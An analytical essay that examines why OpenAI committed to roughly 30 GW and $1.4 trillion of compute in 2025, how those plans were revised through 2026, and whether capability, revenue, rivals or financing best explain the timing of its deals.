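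Anthropic, a competitor, provides some of the best evidence that revenue per gigawatt can rise. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. These are presumably yearly figures, since Oracle's average price to OpenAI falls within that cost range. Anthropic would then be earning $50 billion per gigawatt, almost five times what OpenAI earned in 2025. The comparison favors Anthropic, because the estimate appears to cover only the capacity that serves customers, while OpenAI's figure includes research. Still, it suggests that customers will pay far more for some uses of AI than OpenAI's 2025 average indicates.

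### How early OpenAI had to order

The third premise has the most support. Altman told Stratechery that several things had to be ready at the same time: electricity, buildings, power equipment, chip factories, customer demand and a business to pay for it all. Friar said in June 2026 that OpenAI needs capital two to three years before the revenue arrives, according to a summary of All-In's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026). OpenAI signed the Oracle contract about two years ahead.

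But lead times vary, and Amazon could supply some computing at once. A wait of two or three years justifies ordering in 2025 for 2027 or 2028, but not for 2032. The long contracts exist because a supplier borrowing to build a data center wants a customer who will pay for many years.

Long lead times, which Altman cited in 2025 as a reason to hurry, also make mistakes more likely. Friar wrote in July 2026 that "discipline" was essential because models, products and demand change much faster than infrastructure.

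### Shortage against surplus

A rough calculation based on OpenAI's own revenue suggests that a surplus of compute would cost the company more than a shortage, contrary to Altman's claim that a shortage is the worse risk. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year. If a gigawatt brings in $10.5 billion when customers use it, OpenAI would miss out on $2 billion of profit by having one too few and lose $8.5 billion by having one too many. On these figures, it should add the gigawatt only if the chance of needing it is above 81%.

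The answer reverses with Anthropic's reported revenue of $50 billion per gigawatt and a cost of $13 billion. Lacking a needed gigawatt would mean forgoing $37 billion in profit, while an idle one would lose $13 billion, so a gigawatt is worth building if the chance of needing it is above 26%. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the second. Altman's view of the risks was reasonable if OpenAI expected each gigawatt to earn much more in future, but its results up to 2025 did not show that it would.

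The calculation leaves out some of the harm a shortage can do. Customers who hit usage limits may leave for good, and a lack of chips slows the research that produces the next model. SemiAnalysis writes, for example, that Microsoft's agreement to supply OpenAI with $250 billion of computing left Microsoft too short of computing to take full advantage of OpenAI's models in its own products.

Altman's argument also leaves out who would pay for idle data centers. He was writing about the risk "to OpenAI", which would share any loss with its suppliers and their lenders. He could be right that a shortage was the bigger risk for OpenAI, even if a surplus would be worse for all of them combined.

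Altman cited usage limits and delayed features as evidence that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much. These were good evidence of a shortage in 2025, but they could not show that OpenAI would still be short with 16 times the capacity. The shortage continued into early 2026, when Friar said on a panel that compute was still the main constraint, according to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*.

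Part of the shortage was also OpenAI's choice. Altman told a16z that when chips run short, OpenAI almost always puts research ahead of its products. Some customers faced limits because OpenAI chose to use chips for future models instead. Research is a real use for chips, but it brings in no revenue until the new models start making money.

### Why 30 GW and not some other amount

If all four premises are true, they give OpenAI a reason to order a lot of compute early, but they do not establish that the total should be $1.4 trillion. They would support 20 GW or 60 GW equally well.

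Brockman described a demand for chips with hardly any upper limit. He said in the podcast that ideally everyone would have an AI agent running all day on their own chip, which would take 10 billion chips. OpenAI had estimated in July that about 5 GW would run two million chips. At that rate, 10 billion chips would need 25,000 GW, more than 30 times peak US electricity demand. Altman's favorite argument against the idea of an AI bubble, which he gave to Cowen, is that nobody knows how far intelligence can go beyond the human level or what people could do with it. This may be true, but no one can use it to work out how many data centers to build.

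Altman also said that making chips more efficient would not reduce the need for them, because "you optimize by 10x and there's 20x more demand". If so, OpenAI would need twice as many chips after a tenfold improvement. But if prices also fell tenfold, 20 times as much use would only double its revenue.

The October 29 post is the main exception, because Altman named a pace of building that he did not yet feel able to justify. He was evidently confident enough in future models to justify 30 GW, but not a gigawatt a week. He did not explain how he reached either judgment.

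### How far to trust the explanations

Altman was negotiating while he gave these reasons. He told Horowitz that a bet of this size needed the support of "the whole industry", or a big part of it, and that people should expect many more partnerships in the coming months. The Broadcom announcement came five days later, and OpenAI was still trying to finish its contract with Nvidia. Even Gerstner, who asked the most skeptical question, was an OpenAI investor, as Weinberg points out in *Mixed OpenAI Investor Signals*. Suppliers and investors were more likely to commit money if they believed much better models were coming, so Altman had reason to say so whether or not he was sure of it.

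His remark about current models is a little more persuasive than the rest because he gave up an easier defense. In September he had told reporters that the full building program would not meet demand for ChatGPT alone. Two weeks later, he conceded that current models did not justify the pace. Both statements can be true if he expected better models to increase ChatGPT's use. But he was also asking listeners to trust in models that only OpenAI had seen.

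OpenAI's leaders gave most of these explanations after the company had signed with Oracle, Nvidia and AMD, so they may have been justifying decisions already made. *Three Observations* is the best evidence against this, since it contains the core of the argument and dates from February. But Altman believed that argument all spring, when OpenAI signed contracts worth only $15.9 billion, so it cannot explain why the large deals came in the summer and autumn. He explained the sudden run of agreements more simply to Cowen, saying that more of the world wanted to work with OpenAI, "so deals are quicker to negotiate".

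The figures Altman and OpenAI gave in private were at least as ambitious as the public ones. The 250 GW target Altman gave employees was more than eight times the total he gave the public a month later. OpenAI also told investors and business partners that it would spend about $16 billion on renting servers in 2025 and that this could reach around $400 billion in 2029, according to the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI's hunger for computing power has Sam Altman dashing around the globe*. Its publicly stated total averages only $175 billion a year. If Altman had been exaggerating for the public, the private figures would probably have been lower. But they do not settle whether he was exaggerating, because OpenAI wanted money from the investors, and a chief executive may set employees a target he does not expect to reach.

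OpenAI's leaders also emphasized rivals more in private. In his note to employees, Altman stressed competition with richer companies, whereas in October he told Stratechery that AI would not be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it". OpenAI later told investors in a memo that it had 1.9 GW of compute in 2025, compared with an estimated 1.4 GW for Anthropic, and that the gap was widening (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). By July 2026, Brockman was arguing publicly that compute would decide the AI race (interview with Kantrowitz, 2026, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Competition probably mattered more in 2025 than Altman's public explanations suggest.

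OpenAI's use of its chips, its scarcest resource, is stronger evidence that it believes in better models than anything its leaders said. The company gives research priority over products and turns away revenue it could have now. The accounts support Altman on this point, since about 62% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 went to research and development. But fear of falling behind could lead to the same choice, and even a strong belief in next year's model is not a reason to commit to 30 GW.

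Altman conceded in December that training costs were growing faster than revenue, and said a constant shortage of computing power was holding revenue back, according to Wallstreetcn's *Altman faces $1.4 trillion skepticism* (2025). Friar seems to have been more worried. According to studioalpha, Reuters reported in 2026 that she had raised concerns inside OpenAI about future computing contracts if revenue did not keep up. She and Altman responded that they agreed on buying as much compute as possible. In her July essay, though, Friar wrote that the objective was "not to build the most infrastructure", and that OpenAI based its investments on evidence such as user growth, business contracts, revenue and how fully it was using its existing capacity. She did not say what level of any of these would lead OpenAI to order another gigawatt or cancel one.

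## How the plan moved in 2026, and what that says about the 2025 commitments

OpenAI revised its spending plans several times in 2026, and these revisions are a further test of what drove the plans in 2025. A plan driven by revenue should have shrunk when revenue disappointed, while one driven by better models should have grown when models improved. The test works better for increases than for cuts, because OpenAI had signed contracts worth about $610 billion by the end of 2025. It could easily add to its plans but perhaps could not easily cut them.

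### The $600 billion target

On February 20, 2026, Ghaffary reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and expected 2030 revenue of more than $280 billion. OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to a Reuters story in The Manila Times, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026).

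The new figure looked like a retreat from Altman's $1.4 trillion, but it came after a year in which OpenAI's revenue beat a projection. Reuters' source said that revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, compared with the $10 billion projected.

OpenAI's internal forecasts for revenue and cash burn rose even as its public compute total appeared to fall by more than half. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that the company had raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27%. It expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030. It also expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

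(The sum of $665 billion also appears in OpenAI's March accounts as the value of its purchase commitments. A forecast of costs and a total of signed contracts are different things, so the match may be a coincidence.)

### Why $600 billion need not be a cut

Altman's $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to 2033, whereas the $600 billion stops at 2030. 史 (2026), in *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测*, pointed out that the later figure also covers only compute, while Altman spoke of AI infrastructure more broadly. OpenAI's bills will grow as data centers open, but if spending were even, five years of Altman's plan would cost $875 billion, and $600 billion would be a cut of about 31%.

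Capacity is a better basis for comparison. In an April memo, OpenAI told investors it was planning for 30 GW by 2030, Kim reported. Altman had named the same capacity in October. If OpenAI's capacity grows by the same percentage every year, from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, the company would use about 52 gigawatt-years of computing over those five years (a gigawatt-year is one gigawatt running for a year). That would cost $490 billion at the rate implied by Altman's October total, about $9.3 billion per gigawatt-year, or about $700 billion at the Oracle contract's average price of $13.3 billion.

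The February target falls between the two, so OpenAI could have kept the whole 30 GW plan and still expected to pay only $600 billion by 2030. Much of the rest would be due after 2030, since nearly all the costs of a data center that opens that year come after it opens.

This depends on how early the capacity arrives. If OpenAI added the same number of gigawatts every year, it would use about 80 gigawatt-years by the end of 2030 and pay at least $740 billion. According to Quartz, the April memo projected capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, which suggests an early build-up. OpenAI may therefore have set the February figure too low for its own plan, or it may have expected cheaper computing.

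史 thought OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had switched to the $600 billion figure to calm the markets. That is plausible, because a shorter period makes the bill look smaller without any change to the plan. Investors heard the low number, which was in dollars, two months before they heard the high number, which was in gigawatts.

### Nvidia's smaller investment

Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 GW, but in early 2026 that plan became a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia was to buy the shares as part of a larger funding round, which raised $122 billion by March, according to 鲍's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026).

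OpenAI was still aiming for 30 GW in April, even though Nvidia's investment had shrunk. If OpenAI had wanted those 10 GW only because Nvidia's money came with them, its plan should have shrunk too. This weakens the idea that OpenAI inflated its capacity target in September 2025 just to collect more from Nvidia.

It does not rule out fundraising as a motive, because OpenAI replaced the possible $70 billion it lost from Nvidia with money from other investors, and the round as a whole raised more than Nvidia had ever offered. Still, OpenAI expected to run out of the new money as early as 2028 at its current rate of spending. Nobody has seen how it would plan if investors in general became unwilling to fund it.

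### Missed targets in April

Reports that ChatGPT had missed revenue and user targets, and that Friar was worried about paying for future computing contracts, came out in April. She and Altman jointly denied any disagreement that month. Friar told an interviewer that OpenAI was "beating our plan" overall, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), but she declined to claim that OpenAI had "hit on absolutely everything". The company would not give revenue numbers. The missed ChatGPT revenue target is consistent with February's report that OpenAI's revenue had beaten its projection, because ChatGPT is only part of the business and the $10 billion projection may have been older or more cautious than the internal target.

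On April 29, OpenAI announced that it had passed its 10 GW goal for the United States, having secured more than 3 GW of capacity in the previous 90 days. It must have known by January how ChatGPT had done in 2025, so a plan that closely followed current revenue should have slowed down in those months. This is only moderate evidence that the plan did not closely follow revenue, because OpenAI had probably been negotiating some of these deals since 2025, and its total revenue was growing fast even where it fell short of a target. OpenAI said it was building more because demand was rising, and did not mention the missed targets.

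OpenAI's April investor memo had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim. OpenAI wrote that it had identified more than 8 GW, and a source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 GW would come from. That left about 8 GW of the 30 GW unaccounted for. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the memo after its rival Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model.

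The 30 GW target was already six months old, so Mythos did not prompt it, but Mythos may be why OpenAI chose that week to advertise the target. Even when a competitor had the better model, OpenAI could still tell investors that it had more computing power on the way.

### The July forecasts

On July 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 to about $750 billion, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026). In September, the Financial Times reported that a presentation OpenAI had also prepared in July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

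| Figure | Amount ($ billion) | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's total, October and November 2025 | 1,400 | Eight years, to 2033 | Total cost of about 30 GW |
| Target given to investors, February 2026 | 600 | Through 2030 | Compute |
| Internal forecast, early 2026 | 665 | Through 2030 | Training and running AI |
| Forecast reported in July 2026 | 750 | Through 2030 | Computing power |
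| Presentation from July 2026 | 856 | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

The presentation's figure is 43% higher than February's, but Stan warned that part of the difference may come from counting infrastructure as well as compute. The other July figure, $750 billion, supports his warning. OpenAI is unlikely to have raised its forecast by $106 billion within the same month, and the New York Times was still reporting $750 billion in September. If the $106 billion is infrastructure that the February target left out, the increase was 25% from that target, or 13% from the internal forecast of $665 billion.

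OpenAI may also have raised its spending by $150 billion by building some capacity sooner, while keeping its October 2025 target of 30 GW. At Altman's cost per gigawatt, adding capacity evenly until it reached 30 GW would require about $740 billion by 2030, almost exactly the new forecast.

The revenue forecast rose too. The July presentation showed revenue of $350 billion in 2030, 25% more than the $280 billion in February, and $36 billion in 2026, up from the $30 billion that 史 cited from reports early in the year. Revenue from 2026 through 2030 would total about $840 billion, so OpenAI expected to spend more on compute and infrastructure alone than it would take in.

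Nonetheless, the July presentation showed OpenAI burning $278 billion in cash, down from the about $305 billion it had forecast in May. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction, since their spending does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow. 鲍 attributed it partly to better sales. Both may have helped. The July figure was still higher than the early 2026 forecast, which had added $111 billion to expected cash burn and more than doubled it, implying a total of less than $222 billion.

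OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, so it had reason to look like a large and growing customer. In February it had been speaking to potential investors, who found a smaller bill more attractive. The direction of the revision is clear from all the figures, but an exact percentage would be misleading.

### What came before the July increase

The Journal attributed the higher forecast to new agreements with cloud companies. The largest known agreement was with Amazon, whose $38 billion contract OpenAI reportedly expanded in late February to $138 billion over eight years, including 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. If OpenAI spends the additional $100 billion at an even rate, it would spend roughly $60 billion of it by the end of 2030, or about 40% of the $150 billion increase.

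OpenAI expanded the Amazon contract only about a week after news of the $600 billion target, so the two companies must have been negotiating when OpenAI gave investors that number. OpenAI may have left the expansion out of the target because it was not yet signed. If so, part of July's increase came from a decision OpenAI had nearly made in February.

OpenAI was also starting to develop data centers itself. On July 22 it announced Project Camellia in Georgia, where it had contracted for 3.2 GW of power, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). It planned to invest at least $20 billion there, and construction would need at least another $10 billion, not counting chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. 史 connected the project to the poor progress of the joint company from January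 2025. OpenAI had wanted to build its own sites in 2025 but could not borrow cheaply enough, so Camellia looks more like a return to that plan than a response to anything new that summer.

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose about 20% in July alone as it released new models, 鲍 reported. By then it was above $40 billion, twice the level at the end of 2025, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026). The July jump seems to support both the capability and the revenue explanations, but it came too late to have prompted the Amazon contract or the land and power purchases in Georgia. It could have affected the revenue forecast in the July presentation if OpenAI had the month's early results in time.

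Capability and revenue are also hard to separate in the July figures. New models brought in more money within weeks, so an executive who expects better models also expects more revenue. OpenAI had cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download. If revenue rose by a fifth while prices were falling, use must have grown even faster, and that use takes up data center capacity.

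Anthropic was buying on a similar scale. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it signed agreements worth up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 GW of capacity, according to a count by The Information that Parekh cites. Amazon and Google account for 11 GW of this. Late in 2025, Anthropic had told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. Its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, well above OpenAI's, although the two companies count revenue differently.

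*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) presented OpenAI's higher forecast as an attempt to give its models an edge while companies were competing hard for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic were buying from some of the same suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft had contracts with both, and AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 GW of chips. Anthropic signed deals throughout those 11 months, so competition is a better explanation for OpenAI's continued buying than for a new forecast in July.

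Anthropic increased its compute plans by a larger factor than OpenAI did, although it had different leaders, different finances and a more cautious reputation on spending. Something the two companies had in common, such as stronger models and the demand for them, is therefore a more likely cause of the 2026 increases than OpenAI's particular need for cash. This reasoning applies less well to 2025, when OpenAI signed its largest contracts before Anthropic had begun buying at this pace.

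OpenAI was still short of computing power. Brockman, its president, said that summer, "Right now we have to make hard decisions on what models we actually train". In September, a person familiar with OpenAI's figures told the New York Times that the company still had far too little computing power, according to 鲍 and 张 in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. These statements support Altman's judgment in 2025 that a shortage was the more likely problem, at least for the first year. But they are weak evidence about 2030, and they come from people with an interest in more building.

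Compute spending was still a source of tension between Friar and Altman in July, three months after their joint denial, according to OODA Loop's extract from the Journal. The forecast went up anyway, so Friar's concerns did not stop the expansion, though OpenAI might have committed to even more without them.

### The Ohio lease

On August 17, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. The lease gives OpenAI up to roughly 8 GW of computing capacity, with the first 800 MW due in 2028, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Deccan Chronicle. Construction is due to run through 2032, so OpenAI will pay for most of this capacity after 2030. The lease can therefore account for little of the $750 billion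 or the $856 billion.

Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW in Ohio. Its 2025 letter of intent had instead planned for it to give OpenAI $100 billion in cash for shares. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, Nvidia will pay only if OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant comes forward and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss. Nvidia would then make up the difference.

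Like the government backstop Friar had suggested in 2025, Nvidia's guarantee should make borrowing cheaper. This mattered in the summer of 2026, when even Meta had to pay 7.5% interest on bonds for a data center in Texas. Before the deal, OpenAI had reportedly hoped Nvidia would guarantee as much as $250 billion for a 10 GW project, or $25 billion per gigawatt. The final agreement covers less than half that capacity, at almost the same amount per gigawatt. The Journal's sources said Nvidia might later extend its support to the whole campus.

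The lease also suited a company preparing to go public. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported that OpenAI's capital expenditure was just $46 million in a quarter because other companies were paying to build its data centers. OpenAI had planned to list in the autumn but postponed. It cited public concern about AI's risks, while some investors told the Financial Times there were also doubts about how the market would value a company with such large losses. Because the filing was confidential, it did not make the cancellation terms of OpenAI's contracts public.

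The Ohio deal gave Nvidia and OpenAI a specific site. They had not named any when they announced 10 GW in September 2025. The deal also gave SoftBank a large role again after the joint company's poor progress. The partners and the scale were much the same as in 2025, but the risk was distributed differently, because a landlord would own the buildings and a supplier would insure the landlord. This let OpenAI sign for 20 years even though it expected its cash to last only until about 2028.

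## Capability, revenue, rivals and fundraising compared across the steps

OpenAI signed or announced eleven sizable compute deals in 2025. The timing of the large ones best matches the availability of outside financing, because they came when suppliers were willing to bear much of the cost. Revenue growth fits the overall size of the plan but not its timing. Public AI results and rivals' spending plans match the deal dates poorly.

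For each deal, the last four columns give the latest known event of each kind before the deal's first disclosure.

| Deal | Signed or first disclosed | Announced | Size | Capability | Revenue or demand | Rivals | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | January 20 | January 21 | $500 billion | o3 preview, December 2024 | Run rate of about $6 billion, end of 2024 | xAI data center, September 2024 | $6.6 billion round, October 2024 |
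| CoreWeave | March 10 | March 10 | Up to $11.9 billion | GPT-4.5, February | Chip shortage, February | Alphabet's $75 billion plan, February | Stargate equity pledges, January |
| CoreWeave, first expansion | May 14 | May 15 | Up to $4 billion | o3 release, April | Image surge, March and April | Meta raises forecast, April | SoftBank-led round, March 31 |
| Stargate UAE | May | May | 1 GW | o3 release, April | Image surge, March and April | Meta raises forecast, April | SoftBank-led round, March 31 |
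| Oracle | June 30 | July 22 | 4.5 GW, $300 billion | o3 release, April | Run rate of $10 billion, June | Meta raises forecast, April | SoftBank-led round, March 31 |
| Broadcom | Early September | October 13 | 10 GW | GPT-5, August | Run rate of $13 billion, August | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raise forecasts, July | SoftBank-led round, March 31 |
| Nvidia | September 22 | September 22 | 10 GW | GPT-5, August | Run rate of $13 billion, August | Microsoft's Wisconsin data center, September | Nvidia's offer to invest, summer |
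| CoreWeave, second expansion | September 25 | September 25 | Up to $6.5 billion | GPT-5, August | Run rate of $13 billion, August | Microsoft's Wisconsin data center, September | Nvidia's investment plan, September 22 |
| AMD | October 5 | October 6 | 6 GW | Sora 2, September 30 | Sora app tops Apple's chart, early October | Microsoft's Wisconsin data center, September | Employee share sale, October 2 |
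| Microsoft | October 28 | October 28 | $250 billion | Sora 2, September 30 | Sora app tops Apple's chart, early October | Anthropic starts large purchases, October | AMD warrant, October 6 |
| Amazon | November 3 | November 3 | $38 billion | Sora 2, September 30 | Sora app tops Apple's chart, early October | Rivals report higher spending, October 29 and 30 | Recapitalization, October 28 |

Six of the eleven announcements came in the six weeks from September 22 to November 3. A convincing trigger for these six must be something that changed between spring and autumn.

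### Revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion*. OpenAI later gave a figure of $6 billion for 2024. The June number excludes licensing revenue, so the two sources may count revenue differently. Epoch AI put annualized revenue at $13 billion by August. In November, Altman expected OpenAI to end the year above $20 billion, and *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported that it did.

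| Date in 2025 | Run rate ($ billion) | Stated total ($ billion) | Total as a multiple of run rate | OpenAI's known new contracts ($ billion) | Contracts as a multiple of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 500 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| June, before Oracle | 10 | 500 | 50 | 16 | 1.6 |
| September, before Nvidia | 13 | 500 | 38 | 316 | 24 |
| Early October | 12 to 13 | 1,000 | 77 to 83 | 322 | 25 to 27 |
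| November | 20 (expected) | 1,400 | 70 | 610 | 31 |

The January, October and November totals suggest that OpenAI's plans only kept pace with its revenue, since the ratio of planned spending to revenue went from 83 to about 80 and then to 70. If revenue had set the size of the plan, one would expect a fairly constant ratio.

But the multiple changed a lot between those dates. OpenAI left its total at $500 billion until September while its run rate doubled, so the multiple fell to 38. It then doubled in about two weeks, far too quickly for revenue to explain. (The $1 trillion in October was the Financial Times' tally, not OpenAI's own total.)

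The January total also belonged to a joint company that expected SoftBank to arrange most of the money. OpenAI itself planned to contribute $15 billion to $19 billion, about three times its run rate. By November, the contracts it had signed that year came to about 31 times its expected run rate, so its own commitments had grown about tenfold relative to run rate.

The revenue figures aren't consistent either. The October figure of $12 billion to $13 billion comes from several reports summarized in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*, while the November figure of $20 billion was Altman's forecast for the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year. At that pace, the run rate would have been about $16 billion on October 7 and $17 billion on October 28,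 and the multiple would have risen from 62 to 81 in those three weeks instead of falling from 80 to 70.

Partly because the payment period was longer, the average yearly cost fell from 21 times the run rate in January to about nine times the expected run rate in November. By this measure, the plan became easier to afford even as its total nearly tripled.

Epoch AI modelled OpenAI's revenue with one change in the growth rate, and estimated that growth slowed from almost 14-fold to 3.2-fold a year at the end of 2023. At the slower rate, revenue would have grown from its August level to about $21 billion by the end of 2025, close to what OpenAI reported. Revenue therefore seems to have grown about as fast in the spring, when OpenAI signed two fairly small contracts, as it did during the sudden run of deals in the autumn, so revenue growth is a poor explanation for that run.

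OpenAI's 2025 revenue was also close to its forecast. It had told investors to expect $12.7 billion, according to Daily Sabah, and it took in $13.07 billion, 3% more. Its long-range forecast may have changed more. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly expected revenue to reach $100 billion in 2029, Ma noted, and by the end of October 2025 Altman was suggesting 2027. Reaching that level two years early would justify ordering a lot more compute, but Altman made the suggestion offhand on a podcast, after he had agreed to most of the deals.

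Suppliers may also have cared about the level of revenue rather than its growth, because a company with $10 billion a year is a safer customer than one with $5 billion. OpenAI reported reaching $10 billion in June, apparently the month it signed with Oracle. This is the best argument that revenue was a trigger, but in March Oracle was already expecting a large Stargate contract.

OpenAI's executives believe that compute also increases revenue. Friar wrote that more compute between 2023 and 2025 would have brought in customers and money faster. According to Palazzolo and Drew, executives have repeatedly described access to compute as the only limit on revenue growth. If they are right, no revenue figure could be evidence against the plan, because strong revenue would mean that OpenAI can afford more chips and weak revenue would mean that it needs more.

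Revenue growth probably made suppliers more willing to sign, and a plan of this size would have been hard to defend without it. But revenue growth does not explain why the total jumped in September and October.

### Rivals' spending

OpenAI's largest competitors raised their spending plans throughout 2025. The figures below are for capital expenditure, which covers all buildings and equipment, though AI accounted for much of the increase.

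| Company | Earlier in 2025 ($ billion) | July ($ billion) | Late October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 75 | 85 | 91 to 93 |
| Amazon | About 100 (analysts' forecast) | About 118 | About 125 |
| Meta, low end of its range | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Microsoft | 80 | | 34.9 in one quarter |

Alphabet's first two figures come from heise online's *Alphabet significantly exceeds expectations and invests more billions in AI*, and its October figure comes from Fortune (2025). *Big Tech may be breaking the bank for AI* gives the July figures for Amazon and Meta, and CFO Dive gives Amazon's October figure. The low end of Meta's range was $60 billion in January, according to Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, and $70 billion in October, according to TrendForce. Meta raised the low end by only $2 billion in July, so the company must already have raised it to $64 billion in the spring.

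Microsoft is harder to compare because its fiscal year ends in June. According to the news site Cryptopolitan, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, joked on television in January about the hype around Stargate, saying, "I'm good for my $80 billion." TrendForce reported that Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the quarter to September, 74% more than a year earlier.

*Big Tech's $400 Billion AI Spending Spree Drives Valuations to New Highs* (Winkler, Rattner and Herrera) puts the four companies' combined spending for 2025 at nearly $400 billion. OpenAI, with revenue of $13 billion, could not come close to matching this with its own money. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told the Sunday Times (2025) that "AI is a sport of kings" and that Altman knew OpenAI needed to be much bigger to compete. But that was as true in March as in October, so it doesn't explain when OpenAI made each commitment.

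The rivals' increases were also fairly small. Over the year, Meta raised its low end by 17% and Alphabet raised its plan by 21% to 24%, while Amazon ended up about 25% above what analysts had forecast. OpenAI's planned annual spending rose by 40%, and its stated total by 180%. If OpenAI had been trying to keep up with these companies, a smaller increase would have been enough.

OpenAI's announcements usually came before its rivals'. In January, within days of the Stargate launch, Meta announced that it planned to invest up to $65 billion, compared with $39.2 billion the year before (Fortune, 2025). Both companies must have been planning for months, so neither announcement is likely to have prompted the other. In the summer, Oracle disclosed its contract with OpenAI several weeks before Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their spending plans. Altman gave the $1.4 trillion total on October 28,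 the day before Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported their results and two days before Amazon did.

This pattern arises partly because the four companies usually update their forecasts only with their quarterly results, while OpenAI can make an announcement on any day. OpenAI may also have learned about rivals' plans early from suppliers and developers. But outsiders saw OpenAI as one of the companies setting the pace. In July, analysts thought Alphabet had little choice but to follow Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, according to InvestmentNews' *Alphabet boosted by AI, cloud demand as spending needs jump*. When Oracle's shares jumped in September on news of the OpenAI contract, Alphabet and Meta together lost $40 billion of market value, The Economist found.

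Some of the rivals' spending was to supply OpenAI. Cryptopolitan reported that the data center Nadella presented in Wisconsin in September was partly meant for OpenAI's use. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft needs about 7 GW for its $250 billion Azure contract with OpenAI. That is more than twice what $250 billion would buy for seven years at Oracle's average price, so SemiAnalysis may be assuming lower prices or a shorter period. Part of the rise in Microsoft's spending therefore resulted from OpenAI's orders and cannot have caused them. Google also sold computing to OpenAI, which Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* described as both a fix for shortages and a source of leverage over other suppliers.

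OpenAI wanted to lease the whole Abilene site soon after xAI's announcement in September 2024, which is the clearest sign of it reacting to a smaller competitor. No similar sequence is known for the big deals of 2025. Anthropic's large purchases began in October 2025, about four months after OpenAI signed with Oracle, so Anthropic was following OpenAI.

Competition between suppliers fits the dates much better. Nvidia's first proposal to OpenAI would have effectively sidelined SoftBank, according to Jin, and Nvidia returned to the talks in the summer because of Google's chips. AMD then used its shares to win business from Nvidia. Rivalry with other AI companies helps explain why OpenAI wanted to be so large, but competition among its suppliers better explains why it could sign for so much compute in 2025.

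### Capability

Between December 2024 and September 2025, OpenAI produced seven widely reported results: the o3 preview, GPT-4.5, the image generator, the o3 release, the Mathematical Olympiad result, GPT-5 and Sora 2. If new results had triggered deals, the deals would tend to come soon after them. On average, the eleven deals came a little over a month after the most recent result, but a date picked at random from the same period would also fall about a month after one.

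OpenAI's deals did not cluster after its public results, although eleven deals are too few to rule out a weak connection. The longest gap between a result and a deal was two and a half months, from the release of o3 to Oracle's disclosure of its contract. OpenAI had already presented o3 the previous December. The shortest gap was five days, between Sora 2 and the AMD agreement, but AMD and OpenAI had been discussing chips for years.

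OpenAI released something important roughly every seven weeks, so nearly any deal would have come soon after a new model. This makes it easy to find a plausible trigger after the fact, such as GPT-5 for the Nvidia plan.

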